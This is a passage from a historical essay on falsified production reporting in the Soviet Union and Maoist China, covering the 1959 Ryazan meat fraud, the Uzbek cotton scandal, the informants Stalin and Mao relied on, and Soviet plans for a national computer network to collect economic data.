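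Most directors were probably driven by an ordinary fear of losing income and standing. They lost their bonus the same month they missed a plan, whereas a false report might never be discovered and would usually bring only a reprimand if it was. The campaign of 1946–47 briefly made false reporting the greater risk, with prison terms and a few death sentences. By June 1947 the Russian justice minister was asking Moscow to excuse him from further monthly reports, because new cases had almost stopped and none concerned offences committed since the decree.

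## Ryazan meat and Uzbek cotton

After Stalin died in 1953, officials who missed their targets no longer had to fear a firing squad, but two of the most notorious frauds in Soviet history took place in the next thirty years. In 1959 the leaders of Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, reported two and a half times as much meat as the region had produced. From the mid-1970s the leaders of Uzbekistan charged the state each year for hundreds of thousands of tonnes of cotton that did not exist. Both frauds involved the regional leaders whom Moscow relied on to catch dishonest managers.

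### A pledge of three annual plans

Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in milk, butter and meat. Harrison notes that national meat deliveries had to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million by 1965. Ryazan seemed the right place to begin. Its party leader, Aleksei Larionov, had run the region since 1948, and its farms had reported a threefold rise in milk output between 1953 and 1958. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses transcripts of the party's closed inquiries to reconstruct what followed. Several officials told those inquiries that many of the milk figures had been false, so Khrushchev probably chose Ryazan because of an earlier fraud.

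The region had delivered 48,400 tonnes of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958 its party conference promised 75,000. Within days Vladimir Mylarshchikov, a senior agricultural official close to Khrushchev, arrived from Moscow and asked for 150,000, apparently on Khrushchev's behalf. This was "three plans" in a single year and 3.1 times the 1958 deliveries. Larionov agreed. *Pravda* put the pledge on its front page on 9 January, and in February Khrushchev came to Ryazan to praise it.

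Moscow had thus suggested the figure, but Khrushchev seems to have believed that Ryazan could reach it. When the region announced its success that December, he called Larionov a serious man who would never take on an unrealistic obligation. By then Khrushchev had tied his own reputation to the campaign, and other regions were making similar promises.

### What the region counted as meat

Ryazan was almost two months late in declaring that it had fulfilled the first of its three meat plans. On 1 October it was 25,000 tonnes short of the second, and over the next ten days it reported another 26,300 tonnes. It could not meet the third because the region did not have enough cattle.

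Larionov handed the problem to a "meat commission" under V. P. Zenin, a secretary of the regional party committee. Its members took animals from farms and private households, and telephoned district party secretaries before dawn to demand more. One official recalled them ringing at eleven at night for 600 tonnes by nine the next morning. Larionov's deputy warned him that slaughtering young and underweight cattle would destroy the region's reserves. Larionov answered that they had given their word. On 16 December the region announced that it had delivered 150,000 tonnes of meat.

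Investigators sent from Moscow in 1960 worked out what lay behind this figure. The table combines their estimates.

| Source of the reported meat | Tonnes | Share of report |
|---|---|---|
| Ryazan's own production | 60,000 | 40% |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere | 39,500 | 26% |
| Cattle counted before delivery | 31,200 | 21% |
| Sales that existed only on paper | 16,800 | 11% |
| Unexplained | 2,500 | 2% |

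Buyers legally purchased the meat in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow shops, spending 237 million rubles, or 6,000 rubles a tonne. The meat was real, but the head of the regional government admitted in May 1960 that such purchases did not increase the country's food supply.

A rule of August 1959 let farms have thin cattle weighed, count them towards the year's plan and keep them for fattening. Only the extra weight was supposed to count the following year, but some farms counted the whole animal again, and others registered cattle that did not exist. Ryazan's limit for meat counted this way was originally 10,000 tonnes. Zenin said that Dmitrii Polianskii, the head of the Russian republic's government, got Khrushchev's consent to raise it to 31,200. Zenin had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but if he was telling the truth, Khrushchev had agreed that meat not yet delivered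 could make up a fifth of the famous total.

The paper sales were the most dangerous method. Regions could set aside half of any meat above the plan for local people, sold through cooperative shops. In Ryazan the cooperatives sold most of it back to the farms, which delivered it again as new meat, much like the carousels in other regions. Farms, shops, accountants and procurement offices had to issue or accept false receipts. Gorlizki thinks the investigators underestimated these sales. That could account for the unexplained 2,500 tonnes, but so could rounding.

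### Sixty signatures

Moscow had several chances to discover the fraud as it happened. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the agriculture ministry found false reports on 11 state farms. Larionov's deputies hurried to Moscow, and the investigation stopped. In October N. Rozov, a senior statistician, became suspicious of the 26,300 tonnes that had appeared in ten days and sent two officials to check. Rozov recalled them when Larionov demanded it.

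In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for the procurement office in Skopin district, wrote to Khrushchev and to the party control commission. He described how village shops, farms and accountants had exchanged papers for three or four days until the plan was complete, and asked where the meat was. The district's party secretary, F. S. Ponomarev, called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard. More than 60 local dignitaries signed a statement that he was lying, and he backed down.

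Averkii Aristov, who effectively ran the party's bureau for the Russian republic, later defended himself by citing a similar letter with about 60 signatures and asking how Moscow could not have believed so many comrades. But the signatories all depended on the same district secretary, so their letter was hardly better evidence than the word of one witness. Aristov also admitted that he had ignored the warnings because he trusted Larionov.

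Meanwhile Larionov had promised 200,000 tonnes for 1960. He was drinking heavily and often missed work, and by midsummer news of the fraud was leaking out faster than his officials could suppress it. He killed himself on 22 September, the day before his expected dismissal. Thousands of people came to his funeral. Moscow expelled five of the region's leading officials from the party and prosecuted none of them.

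The leadership then issued a false figure of its own. In December 1960 Polianskii told a closed meeting that Ryazan had really delivered 60,000 tonnes and that there had been "no second plan, let alone a third". A week later Aristov sent party leaders across the country an account in which the region had completed two plans. This version protected Khrushchev, who had celebrated the second plan in public.

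Khrushchev allowed investigations elsewhere, and they led to the largest dismissal of regional party leaders since Stalin's death. In May 1961 a decree set a penalty of up to three years in prison for false accounting. When Leonid Brezhnev and Mikhail Suslov removed Khrushchev from power in October 1964, both still held the Ryazan affair against him.

The region's farms had gone almost 350 million rubles into debt and slaughtered hundreds of thousands of cattle. Killing a calf at 150 kilograms added that much to the year's report, but the calf might have yielded 400 kilograms a year or two later, and a slaughtered cow gave no more milk or calves. Popular accounts put Ryazan's meat deliveries in 1960 at about 30,000 tonnes, half the real figure for 1959. The 1960 figure is less reliable than those for 1959, which Moscow's investigators examined in detail.

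### Six million tonnes of cotton

Uzbekistan grew more than 60 percent of Soviet cotton, which the state needed for gunpowder as well as cloth. The historian Riccardo Mario Cucciolla writes in *Hoover Digest* (2018) that the republic more than doubled its output between 1959 and 1981. By the mid-1970s cotton covered over 20,000 square kilometres. Irrigation was draining the Aral Sea, and thousands of children worked in fields treated with pesticides and defoliants. The five-year plan that began in 1976 still set a target of six million tonnes of raw cotton a year. Sharaf Rashidov, who had led the republic's party since 1959, needed to meet such targets to keep Moscow's support.

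False cotton figures had to pass through several organisations. A farm delivered its raw cotton to a state gin, which weighed it, paid for it and separated the fibre from the seeds. The gin then sent the fibre to textile mills, many of them in other republics. Suppose a farm picks 900 tonnes and reports 1,000. The gin's manager signs for 1,000, and the state pays the farm for 100 tonnes that do not exist. Since about a third of raw cotton is fibre, the gin should have 333 tonnes of fibre but has only 300. The manager might write off 13 tonnes as dirt and waste and bribe a mill director to sign for the other 20.

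The farm used its extra money to buy these signatures and the goodwill of officials further up. Republican and local leaders also received medals and state awards for fulfilling the plan. The mill ran short of fibre, but its director could blame poor cotton for his low output.

Estimates of the missing cotton vary. Cucciolla (2017), in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization*, gives 270,000 to 340,000 tonnes a year and a total loss of almost four billion rubles between 1976 and 1983. In a later article, he gives half a million tonnes and a loss of billions of rubles a year. That annual loss is hard to reconcile with the earlier total, which averages about 500 million rubles a year. The tonnages may differ because some sources weigh raw cotton and others fibre.

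If all these figures refer to raw cotton, between 5 and 8 percent of a six-million-tonne harvest was fictitious. This was a far smaller share than in Ryazan, where 60 percent of the reported meat was not the region's own. But the Uzbek fraud lasted much longer and cost more than a hundred times as much. This comparison converts Ryazan's debt of 350 million old rubles into 35 million new ones, at the 1961 rate of ten to one, because Uzbekistan was paid in new rubles.

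The estimates also cast doubt on a common defence of Rashidov, presented in The Tashkent Times, that Moscow's demand for six million tonnes was physically impossible and that the false reporting was a sacrifice he made for his people. If the republic reported six million tonnes and invented half a million, it grew 5.5 million, so the target was less than a tenth too high. Even so, growing that much did terrible harm to farmers' health and their water.

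### The purge and its critics

Yuri Andropov, who had headed the KGB, became Soviet leader in November 1982 and began a campaign against corruption. In 1983 investigators uncovered large-scale corruption in the Uzbek city of Bukhara, and Rashidov died later that year. Moscow extended the purge in June 1984 and by January 1985 had removed 40 of the republic's 65 regional party secretaries. *The great Uzbek scandal rocks Russia*, a newspaper report from October 1984, described the purge as nearly over, but its largest phase was still to come. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government began sending hundreds of mostly Russian officials to take over key posts.

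It is unclear how many people were involved in the affair. In his 2018 article, Cucciolla writes that 58,000 officials were involved and that 20,000 of them were charged with crimes. In his earlier article, he describes the 20,000 only as officially involved and attributes the 58,000 figure to another historian, who included people with indirect connections. In *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia*, Cucciolla (2017) writes that only part of the corruption concerned cotton and that many of the officials were not Uzbeks. The best-known defendant was Yuri Churbanov, Brezhnev's son-in-law and a former deputy interior minister, who was sentenced to 12 years in prison in 1988.

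Two prosecutors, Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, became famous for pursuing the case. A sympathetic Soviet press account, reproduced in *Up Against the "Mafia"* on Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes their team living austerely and borrowing rubles from one another while counting tens of millions in confiscated property. The account also mentions "voluntary acknowledgements of guilt", but in September 1989 the Soviet Union's deputy general prosecutor accused the two men of extorting confessions, including by torture.

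The accusation appeared in the newspaper of the Uzbek party, which had praised the investigations a few years earlier. By then the party had a new leader, Islam Karimov, who was building support by presenting Uzbeks as victims of Moscow. The two prosecutors had also made enemies in Moscow by accusing members of the central leadership. Both the Uzbek party and its critics in Moscow had reasons to discredit the prosecutors, but the accusation could still be true. An Uzbek commission reviewed more than 40,000 documents and worked with the republic's supreme court to clear almost 3,500 prisoners.

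Karimov later restored Rashidov's reputation too. The Moscow Times' *Rashidov Rehabilitated* describes the whole government taking buses to the Samarkand area to celebrate "the end of our persecution". Neither the ceremony nor the clearing of prisoners shows that the missing cotton existed. It seems most likely that the fraud was real but that prosecutors convicted innocent people of taking part in it.

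### The story of the spy satellites

Cucciolla attributes the first inquiries into the fraud to the KGB and the prosecutor's office. Facts and Details' *Late Soviet Period in Uzbekistan* repeats a popular story that the scheme was exposed after spy satellites found many cotton fields empty, but no archival study or Soviet document seems to confirm this.

Officials could have invented half a million tonnes of cotton without leaving any fields empty. If every farm reported 9 percent more than it picked, every field would look normal from above. Six million tonnes from 20,000 square kilometres is an average yield of about three tonnes per hectare, so inventing the same amount through empty fields would have taken some 1,700 square kilometres, which a satellite could certainly have photographed. The cotton was missing from the gins and mills, where an auditor with access to the stores had a much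 better chance of finding the fraud. Unless a document turns up, the satellite story is best treated as a legend.

### Fear without mass terror

Larionov's subordinates were afraid, and joked that he would hang the region's leaders from hooks in his office ceiling if they missed the target. They in fact expected a milder punishment. An anonymous letter-writer explained that anyone who objected would be called a coward, expelled from the party and left without a job. This threat was enough to make them report output 150 percent above the real figure, an exaggeration between those of Sichuan and Henan in 1958. Even if the purchased meat counts as genuine output, the excess was still about 50 percent.

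The risks were higher in Uzbekistan. False accounting by itself now carried up to three years in prison, but large-scale theft and bribery could bring a death sentence. Soviet courts sentenced a few of the accused to death, including the republic's former minister for cotton ginning, Vakhobzhan Usmanov. Before 1983, though, officials had little reason to expect this. Leaders in Moscow had tolerated the fraud for years, so for a local official, refusing to take part was more immediately dangerous than joining in.

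Gorlizki argues that fear alone cannot explain Ryazan. The paper sales needed many accomplices, who had to trust one another because any of them could have saved himself by informing. Larionov had promoted his closest district secretaries for years and protected them from inspectors. Of the 18 whom Gorlizki identifies as Larionov's allies in 1956, 15 were still in office in May 1960. A week before Larionov died, seven district secretaries met secretly in a wood to plan an appeal on his behalf.

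Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region that was competing to lead the meat campaign. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as harsh as Ryazan's, but he constantly dismissed his subordinates. Between 1956 and 1959 he replaced 42 first secretaries in a region of 42 districts.

| Tonnes of meat, 1959 | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deliveries | 150,000 | 97,000 |
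| Purchases | 39,500 | 37,000 |
| Cattle counted before delivery | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Paper sales | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Officials in both regions bought meat, which was legal. Those in Kirov rarely tried methods that could have ruined them if a colleague informed on them, and many colleagues were willing to inform. The party's Central Committee received 5,281 complaints from Kirov in 1960, a large share of them about Pcheliakov.

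The comparison supports Gorlizki's argument, but two regions cannot prove it. Larionov also had powerful friends in Moscow who halted inspections, so his officials may have felt safe for that reason. Gorlizki notes that close allies of Larionov ran the five Ryazan districts with the most paper sales, but these districts were large. In two of them, paper sales made up only 8 to 9 percent of deliveries, below the regional average of 11 percent. The pattern is clear only in Sasovo and Spassk, where the share was over 20 percent.

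Uzbekistan fits Gorlizki's argument in one respect, since Rashidov had 24 years to build a network of loyal officials. Stalin's purges, which killed or imprisoned huge numbers of people, had repeatedly broken up such networks. The end of mass terror may therefore have made large conspiracies easier to maintain, even though it gave officials less reason to lie.

When Moscow made Uzbek officials afraid again in 1984, hundreds of letters, many of them anonymous, reached the party's central committees in Tashkent and Moscow, and rival officials denounced one another. Some of the accusations were true and helped expose a real fraud. But fear did not simply make officials more truthful, and investigators now had as much reason to find guilty officials as those officials had once had to report large cotton harvests.

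## People outside the chain of command whom Stalin and Mao consulted

Stalin and Mao both distrusted official figures and sometimes sought out informants they knew personally, who could reach them without going through a county or regional committee. These informants differed from the people who wrote to Moscow about false cotton figures in 1984, most of whom were strangers to the officials who read their letters. Whether Stalin and Mao acted on what they heard depended largely on what they stood to lose by believing it.

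### Terekhov's warning

Roman Terekhov took charge of the party in Kharkov, one of Ukraine's main grain regions, in February 1932. Around the end of that year he told Stalin that people there were starving and asked for help. *Famine in Ukraine*, a chapter in a collection of Soviet documents, quotes Stalin's reply but identifies Terekhov only as a representative of the Ukrainian party. Stalin accused him of inventing "a fable about famine" to frighten the leadership. Terekhov described the exchange in *Pravda* on 26 May 1964 and said Stalin had also told him to give up his party posts and join the Writers' Union, where he could write fables for fools to read.

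The story therefore depends on one man's memory of a conversation more than thirty years earlier. Terekhov published it while Khrushchev's government was encouraging attacks on Stalin's reputation. Terekhov's dismissal is better documented. He lost his post on 29 January 1933, and Pavel Postyshev arrived from Moscow to replace him. But the dismissal does not prove that Stalin was punishing him for the warning, because Terekhov's region was also behind on its grain deliveries.

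The shortfall also gave Stalin a reason to distrust Terekhov. On 27 November 1932 Ukraine's leaders complained that five-day deliveries from four regions, including Kharkov, had fallen by 574,000 puds, or about 9,400 tonnes. They wrote that rain and other objective causes could not explain the fall, and blamed organised sabotage. Nine days later they banned all trade in six villages, two of them in Terekhov's region, for failing to deliver. A regional secretary who asked for grain at this point was also asking Moscow to excuse his own failure. Stalin sent a new secretary to collect more grain, rather than someone to find out whether Terekhov was right.

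### Sholokhov's letters

Mikhail Sholokhov, a novelist in his twenties, had no grain quota to meet. He lived in Veshenskaya, a Cossack settlement on the Don, and was already famous for *Quiet Don*, his novel about the civil war. Longreads' *Stalin's Scheherazade* (2019), an extract from Brian Boeck's biography of him, describes an earlier letter to Stalin about collective farms that were working their horses to death. Sholokhov, who had toured dozens of farms, pointed out that managers were saving ten rubles' worth of grain by starving horses worth a hundred, which would not persuade other peasants that collective farming was better. He asked for a commission to investigate.

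In 1931 the writer Maxim Gorky invited Sholokhov to his Moscow house, where Stalin was waiting to question him about the novel. Editors were holding up the third volume, partly because it showed Soviet officials abusing Cossacks and provoking a revolt in 1919. Sholokhov defended those passages and said that Soviet archives supported them. He was less open about his sympathetic portrait of an anti-Soviet general, which he had taken largely from anti-Soviet memoirs. Boeck has to guess at some of the conversation, but it clearly went well. Stalin admired the novel, and the third volume began to appear the following year.

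On 4 April 1933 Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about how officials were collecting grain around Veshenskaya. In the letter, reproduced in *From the correspondence between M.A.Sholokhov and I.V. Stalin* (2020), he described officials setting each collective farmer an individual quota, then evicting families and selling their property. He said that Ovchinnikov gave the instructions and Sharapov supervised the work. He also reported torture. Sholokhov had seen much of this himself, but he was not entirely disinterested, because the party had removed some of his friends from local leadership for failing to deliver grain.

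Stalin telegraphed on 16 April to ask how much grain was needed. Sholokhov replied by letter that at least 49,000 of the Veshenskaya district's 50,000 people were hungry. Stalin complained that Sholokhov had wasted time by not sending a telegram. He granted Veshenskaya a total of 120,000 puds (nearly 2,000 tonnes) and a neighbouring district 40,000 puds. Veshenskaya received about 40 kilograms for each hungry person, enough to keep most of them alive until the harvest. Stalin also sent Matvei Shkiryatov, a senior party inspector, to investigate. In July the Politburo punished several of the officials responsible, mostly with reprimands.

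Stalin wrote again on 6 May. He thanked Sholokhov for revealing that officials sometimes struck friends when aiming at enemies, but told him he had seen only one side. *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine* (Ellman 2005) quotes Stalin's accusation that the region's "esteemed grain growers" had staged a sit-down strike. Stalin wrote that they had been willing to leave the workers and the Red Army without bread, and were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. He thus accepted Sholokhov's evidence of cruelty, but not that his own grain policy had caused the hunger.

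Historians disagree about how to interpret the reply. Ellman thinks Stalin may have been accusing the peasants of what he was doing to them, using starvation as a weapon. He considers this evidence only circumstantial and notes that many collective farmers really had refused to work in 1932. Ellman reports that Davies and Wheatcroft put more emphasis on the grain, the inquiry, and how Khrushchev's government later distorted the correspondence to discredit Stalin. In their answer to Ellman, *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33*, they insist that Stalin's perceptions are also central to their account.

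Stalin gave up little by helping Sholokhov. The grain for both districts came to about 2,600 tonnes, less than 0.2 percent of what the state still had in store that July. He could blame the torture on local officials and leave the procurement system as it was. If he had accepted Terekhov's warning, he would have had to admit that one of the country's main grain regions was starving, and other regional secretaries could have asked for the same relief. The difference in how he treated the two men therefore does not show that he simply trusted writers more than party secretaries.

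Sholokhov took a similar risk during the terror when he wrote to Stalin in February 1938 about torture in the prisons of his region. Later that year he learned that the local secret police were preparing a case against him and fled to Moscow, where Stalin took his side. Xiang Jidong (2003), in *一九三零年代的蕭洛霍夫*, cites the literary scholar Lan Yingnian, who thinks that Stalin protected Sholokhov to strengthen his own power. Lan argues that *Quiet Don* was useful against Leon Trotsky's remaining followers because it exposed abuses by the Red Army from the time when Trotsky, Stalin's great rival, was in charge of it. The theory also fits Stalin's treatment of Sholokhov's earlier letters, because their revelations damaged people other than Stalin.

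### When insiders could object

Some party officials also gave Stalin unwelcome information without suffering for it at the time. In early 1933 the leadership discussed deporting three million people, then two million, half of them to Siberia. Ellman cites a telegram of 10 February in which Robert Eikhe, the party leader of West Siberia, told Stalin the plan was completely unrealistic. He said that taking even 100,000 people before the rivers thawed would require so many horses that forestry and farming would suffer. A month later the Politburo halved the number for Siberia to 500,000. Only about 132,000 people eventually arrived in West Siberia.

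Eikhe had an obvious interest in a lower number, because he would have had to house and feed the deportees. But he questioned only whether his region could take so many, not whether the state should deport peasants, and Moscow could check his arguments about boats and horses. He may not have been the main reason for the reduction. Ellman suggests that the leadership came to see starvation as a cheaper way of removing "class enemies", and the historian Oleg Khlevniuk thinks that officials failed to organise the new settlements.

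In February 1932, a year before the worst of the famine, Ukraine's head of state, Hryhorii Petrovsky, suggested letting international charities into the hungry districts. Stanislav Kosior, the Ukrainian party leader, seems not to have passed the idea on to Stalin, probably because he thought Moscow would refuse. The next month he did obtain 110,000 tons of seed grain for Ukraine, mainly from the central government. He could request seed as a practical necessity, but appealing to foreign charities would have meant admitting to the world that collectivisation had failed to feed the peasants.

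Kosior later described the famine in terms that suited Stalin even better. In March 1933 he reported that hunger had not yet taught many collective farmers "good sense", citing their poor preparations for the spring sowing. He did not mention that starving people were too weak to work.

### The agencies that were supposed to tell the truth

A novelist could write about one district but could not audit a steel ministry, so Stalin relied on his planners, statisticians, party inspectors and police for regular information. They were not responsible for delivering steel or grain, so they could report a shortfall without admitting a failure of their own. Gosplan, for example, could in principle report accurately that a ministry had missed its plan, which the ministry itself had a reason to hide.

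That independence gave them little protection once Stalin disliked their numbers. He had several heads of the statistical office shot after the 1937 census. In March 1949 he dismissed Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, accusing Gosplan of setting the year's industrial growth target too low and deceiving the government about it. The official decision demanded that Gosplan be objective and honest. Voznesensky was also linked to a group of Leningrad politicians whom Stalin was purging, so the charge may have been a pretext. He was shot in 1950. His successors could reasonably conclude that a cautious estimate was dangerous even if accurate.

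The party control commission failed less visibly. Soviet managers were usually party members, and a court could try them only after the party had investigated and expelled them. Local party committees usually carried out the first inquiry, and they were often the same committees that had reported the manager's success to Moscow. Harrison notes that the commission also sent most of the petitions it received back to local authorities. So a complaint about a factory director could end up with people who had helped him.

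The commission also considered an offender's political value when it weighed the evidence. Harrison cites research by Eugenia Belova and Valery Lazarev, who found that the party became as forgiving of disloyal members as the state was of factories that lost money. In 1989 a Soviet statistical official told an interviewer that the campaign against plan fraud concentrated on petty targets and weakened as the target became more important. So the commission was least useful for finding out whether senior officials were lying, which was what Stalin and his successors most needed to know.

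The secret police had more power and their own network of informers, but they reported what they found as evidence of crime. In December 1932 Stalin sent party officials across the country a police file on Orekhov, a district in Ukraine's Dnepropetrovsk region. It came from Stanislav Redens, head of the Ukrainian secret police and Stalin's brother-in-law. One of the witnesses, a commune chairman named Masliuk, said the district party secretary had told his commune to withdraw its objection that the grain quota was unrealistic. According to Masliuk, the secretary privately agreed with the objection but wanted the commune to pretend to accept the quota. Masliuk thought the secretary wanted to be able to tell his superiors that all was well.

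This was an unusually candid account of how false agreement reached the top. But Redens presented it as resistance to grain collection, and Stalin called the officials enemies with party cards and recommended five to ten years in prison. Stalin said the case seemed typical of many districts. If so, it was also evidence that many district leaders thought their quotas were impossible, but neither man acknowledged this.

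Some of the evidence of sabotage is weak even if the figures are accurate. Masliuk complained that the district had written off 160 hectares of wheat on a neighbouring farm as lost, although the farm had harvested about 100 centners, or ten tonnes, from them. That is roughly 62 kilograms per hectare, about an eighth of the poor average that Ukrainian farms reported that year and less than farmers normally sow as seed, so the district was right to call the crop a failure. Masliuk also testified that his own commune had delivered only 60 percent of its quota under the old leaders, then delivered the rest within two and a half days of their dismissal. The commune may have been hiding grain, but it had also set aside reserves for seed and emergencies, and may have surrendered those.

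Ellman remarks that the "information" from the secret police confirmed what Stalin already believed about saboteurs. Redens had agents in the villages and a personal tie to Stalin, two of the advantages that made Sholokhov persuasive. But Redens's job was to find enemies, and he had much to lose if he reported that there were none.

### Li Rui and the Three Gorges dam

Mao found one of his candid advisers, the hydropower official Li Rui, through a debate over a dam. Engineers had long proposed building a huge dam at the Three Gorges on the Yangtze, and Mao liked the idea enough to put it in a poem. At the Nanning conference in January 1958, he asked Li to debate it in front of him with Lin Yishan, who ran the office planning the Yangtze's development. Lin supported the dam. Li argued that it would cost far too much and produce more electricity than the country could yet use. Mao then had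 both men put their arguments in writing.

Mao preferred Li's essay, postponed the dam and invited Li to become one of his secretaries, a part-time role that let Li write to him directly. He accepted Li's caution even though, at the same conference, he was attacking Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun for their caution about economic growth. Mao had invited the debate over the dam, construction had not begun, and he could change his mind without admitting a mistake, whereas Zhou and Chen were resisting a programme he had already committed himself to.

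Li remained frank as the Great Leap went wrong. By his later account, he and two leaders from Hunan, Zhou Xiaozhou and Zhou Hui, discussed the previous year's errors with Mao at Lushan on 11 July 1959, and Mao joked with them and admitted some of his own. Several of the critics met on the evening of 23 July, after Peng Dehuai's letter and an angry speech by Mao that day, and Zhou Xiaozhou compared Mao to Stalin in his last years. When the leadership found out, it treated the meeting as evidence of a conspiracy. The party expelled Li and sent him to a labour farm in the far north-east, where he went hungry. He later spent eight years in prison.

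Much of what historians know about the private conversations at Lushan comes from Li, who had good reason to resent his treatment and to exaggerate how bravely he had spoken. But his expulsion and imprisonment are not disputed. His access to Mao had encouraged him to speak freely about the Leap while Mao was still willing to joke about it, but it also made him easier to suspect once Mao decided that the critics were acting together.

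### Guards and secretaries in the villages

Mao also collected information from the soldiers who guarded him. From 1955 his guard regiment recruited men from many parts of the country and asked them to report on their villages when they went home on leave. A soldier could find out what his parents were eating without an official visit, and his promotion did not depend on the harvest. After the report on Xinyang reached Mao in October 1960, he sent guards back to their home villages to learn how peasants were living.

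On 26 December, his birthday, Mao also told six of his household staff, including guards and a secretary, to go to Xinyang. He wrote to them that he had chosen it over Shandong because conditions in Xinyang were improving and there was relief grain. He promised them medicine, and beef and mutton if they became very hungry. The letter suggests that he was now willing to learn about the famine from people he trusted, but he was sending them to a place where the worst was over.

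It is hard to say how much the guards' reports mattered. Inspectors from Beijing had already established that hundreds of thousands of people had died in Xinyang, which a soldier on leave could not have found out. The guards could tell Mao whether peasants elsewhere were hungry too, and he had less reason to suspect them of making excuses. But he had been able to use them this way for five years, and if any of them reported starvation in the winter of 1959–60, it had no visible effect on policy.

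In January 1961 Mao called for a year of investigation and sent three of his secretaries to study villages in Zhejiang, Hunan and Guangdong. Tian Jiaying, who led the Zhejiang team, was among the most candid. That spring Mao used the teams' findings in new rules for the communes. In 1962 he sent Tian to Hunan to see how the rules were working. Tian had opposed household farming before he left, but he found that many peasants wanted to farm their own plots under contract, and he recommended allowing it.

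Mao received this advice coldly and soon condemned household farming in public. Tian had found out what peasants wanted, as Mao had asked, but Mao regarded collective agriculture as the foundation of rural socialism. Tian lost influence and killed himself in May 1966, as the Cultural Revolution was beginning. Reporting on how well the communes worked had been safer for him than questioning whether peasants should farm collectively.

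### Liu Shaoqi in Hunan

Liu Shaoqi, the head of state and Mao's deputy in the party, was the most powerful person to investigate in person. Although he was hardly an outsider and had supported the Leap, he bypassed the usual reporting system and spent 44 days in Hunan, his home province, between early April and mid-May 1961. He stayed mostly in the countryside, slept on boards in a farm building and tried to keep the provincial escort small.

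Fan and colleagues note that local officials had usually staged the tours of visiting leaders, and officials tried to manage Liu's as well. He spent over two weeks in the Tianhua brigade near Changsha, which was reputed to be a model. Hu Qiaomu, another of Mao's secretaries, had recently led an investigation that reached a favorable view of it. At first villagers said little in meetings, but Liu talked to people in small groups and learned that they were short of food and that officials had beaten some of them. His long stay helped, because officials could prepare a village for an afternoon's visit much more easily than for one lasting two weeks.

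Peasants told Liu they hated the communal canteens, which wasted food and fuel and left families with nothing to cook at home. Officials had been afraid to criticise the canteens because Mao had praised them as a step towards communism. Liu told villagers they could close the canteens. He returned to his home village in Ningxiang county after almost forty years away and apologised to the people there for how badly they were living.

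Liu took these findings to a party conference in Beijing in May and June. The leadership stopped requiring peasants to eat in canteens, reduced the demand for grain and agreed to send about 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. Liu's visit was only one reason for these changes. Mao had asked for investigations himself, Hu had given him a critical report on the canteens in April, and imported grain was already arriving. But a county secretary who said the canteens were failing could be called a rightist. Liu could expect a hearing because he was head of state, and his rank made it easier for others to agree with what many of them already knew.

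Liu went further in January 1962, when he told about 7,000 officials in Beijing that peasants in Hunan blamed their troubles three parts on nature and seven parts on human error. Mao had by then accepted that mistakes had occurred, but the proportions Liu cited made human error the main cause. According to Liu's family, he told Mao that summer that history would record their part in a famine in which people had eaten one another. Mao was angry that Liu had not defended the Leap and the communes.

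Mao and Liu also disagreed about much else, so Liu's honesty about the famine cannot by itself explain his fall. During the Cultural Revolution Mao's supporters denounced Liu as a traitor, and he died in detention in 1969. His high rank had allowed him to describe the famine to thousands of officials, but it also made him a possible rival whom Mao had reason to fear, unlike a guard who came back with bad news about his village.

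### Trusted sources who said what the ruler hoped to hear

Some outsiders won a ruler's confidence with promises they could not keep. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a peasant family, claimed that he could greatly increase harvests by treating seeds before planting. He had no grain quota to meet, and his practical manner appealed to leaders who distrusted academic scientists. When he attacked his scientific opponents as class enemies at a meeting of collective farmers in 1935, Stalin called out "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!" After the war he promised enormous yields from a branched wheat that interested Stalin. The yields never came, but in 1948 Stalin helped him get genetics banned.

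Qian Xuesen's article on crop yields had a similar appeal for Mao, who admired him. As a rocket scientist, Qian would not lose his post if a county missed its target. Neither he nor Lysenko was part of the hierarchy that reported the harvest, but the ruler's favour still mattered to both. Because he worked outside agriculture, Qian also had little practical knowledge of the harvest. A village team leader could have told Mao that Qian's figures were impossible, but he would have risked his job by doing so.

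Even Sholokhov said different things in public than he told Stalin. In 1932 he published the first volume of *Virgin Soil Upturned*, a novel later taught in Soviet schools, which showed some of the violence of collectivisation but presented the policy as necessary and right. In 1939, a year after his letter about torture, he told a party congress that Soviet literature was better off without the spies and enemies whom the authorities had removed.

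## Replacing officials' reports with machines

Personal informants such as Sholokhov and Mao's guards could not supply the regular figures that a planned economy needed from thousands of places. In the 1960s Soviet computer scientists proposed collecting these figures through a national computer network, which the government never built. Half a century later China connected its air-pollution monitors directly to the central government, and economists used the change to work out how much pollution local officials had been hiding.

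### A network for the planned economy

Colonel Anatoly Kitov ran the defence ministry's Computing Centre No. 1, the first computer centre in the Soviet Union. On 7 January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev that the state should manage the economy with mathematical methods and computers, and gradually link the computers. According to Kitov and Kitova (his son and the daughter of his ally Viktor Glushkov, both clearly sympathetic to him), the leadership accepted everything in the letter except the network. That autumn Kitov sent a bolder plan, later called the Red Book, in which the army and the civilian economy would share one network. He also criticised the defence ministry for being slow to adopt computers. The authorities rejected the plan, expelled him from the party and removed him from his post. Kitov had embarrassed his superiors, which is enough to explain the punishment without supposing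 that they feared what a network might reveal.

Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began work on a similar project in 1962 on the orders of the deputy premier, Aleksei Kosygin. He studied more than a thousand factories, mines, railways, airports and government offices. His design, known by the Russian initials OGAS, had about 100 large computing centres in industrial cities, connected to 20,000 smaller ones at enterprises and other organisations. The network would collect the enterprises' reports in a shared data bank. Planners could use mathematical models to compare plans for the economy.

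Supporters expected less biased decisions as well as more efficient industry and transport, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). A direct link to the enterprise would have removed one source of error. In the earlier illustration of padding at six levels, a figure sent straight from the production team to the capital would have been 222 million tonnes instead of 374 million.

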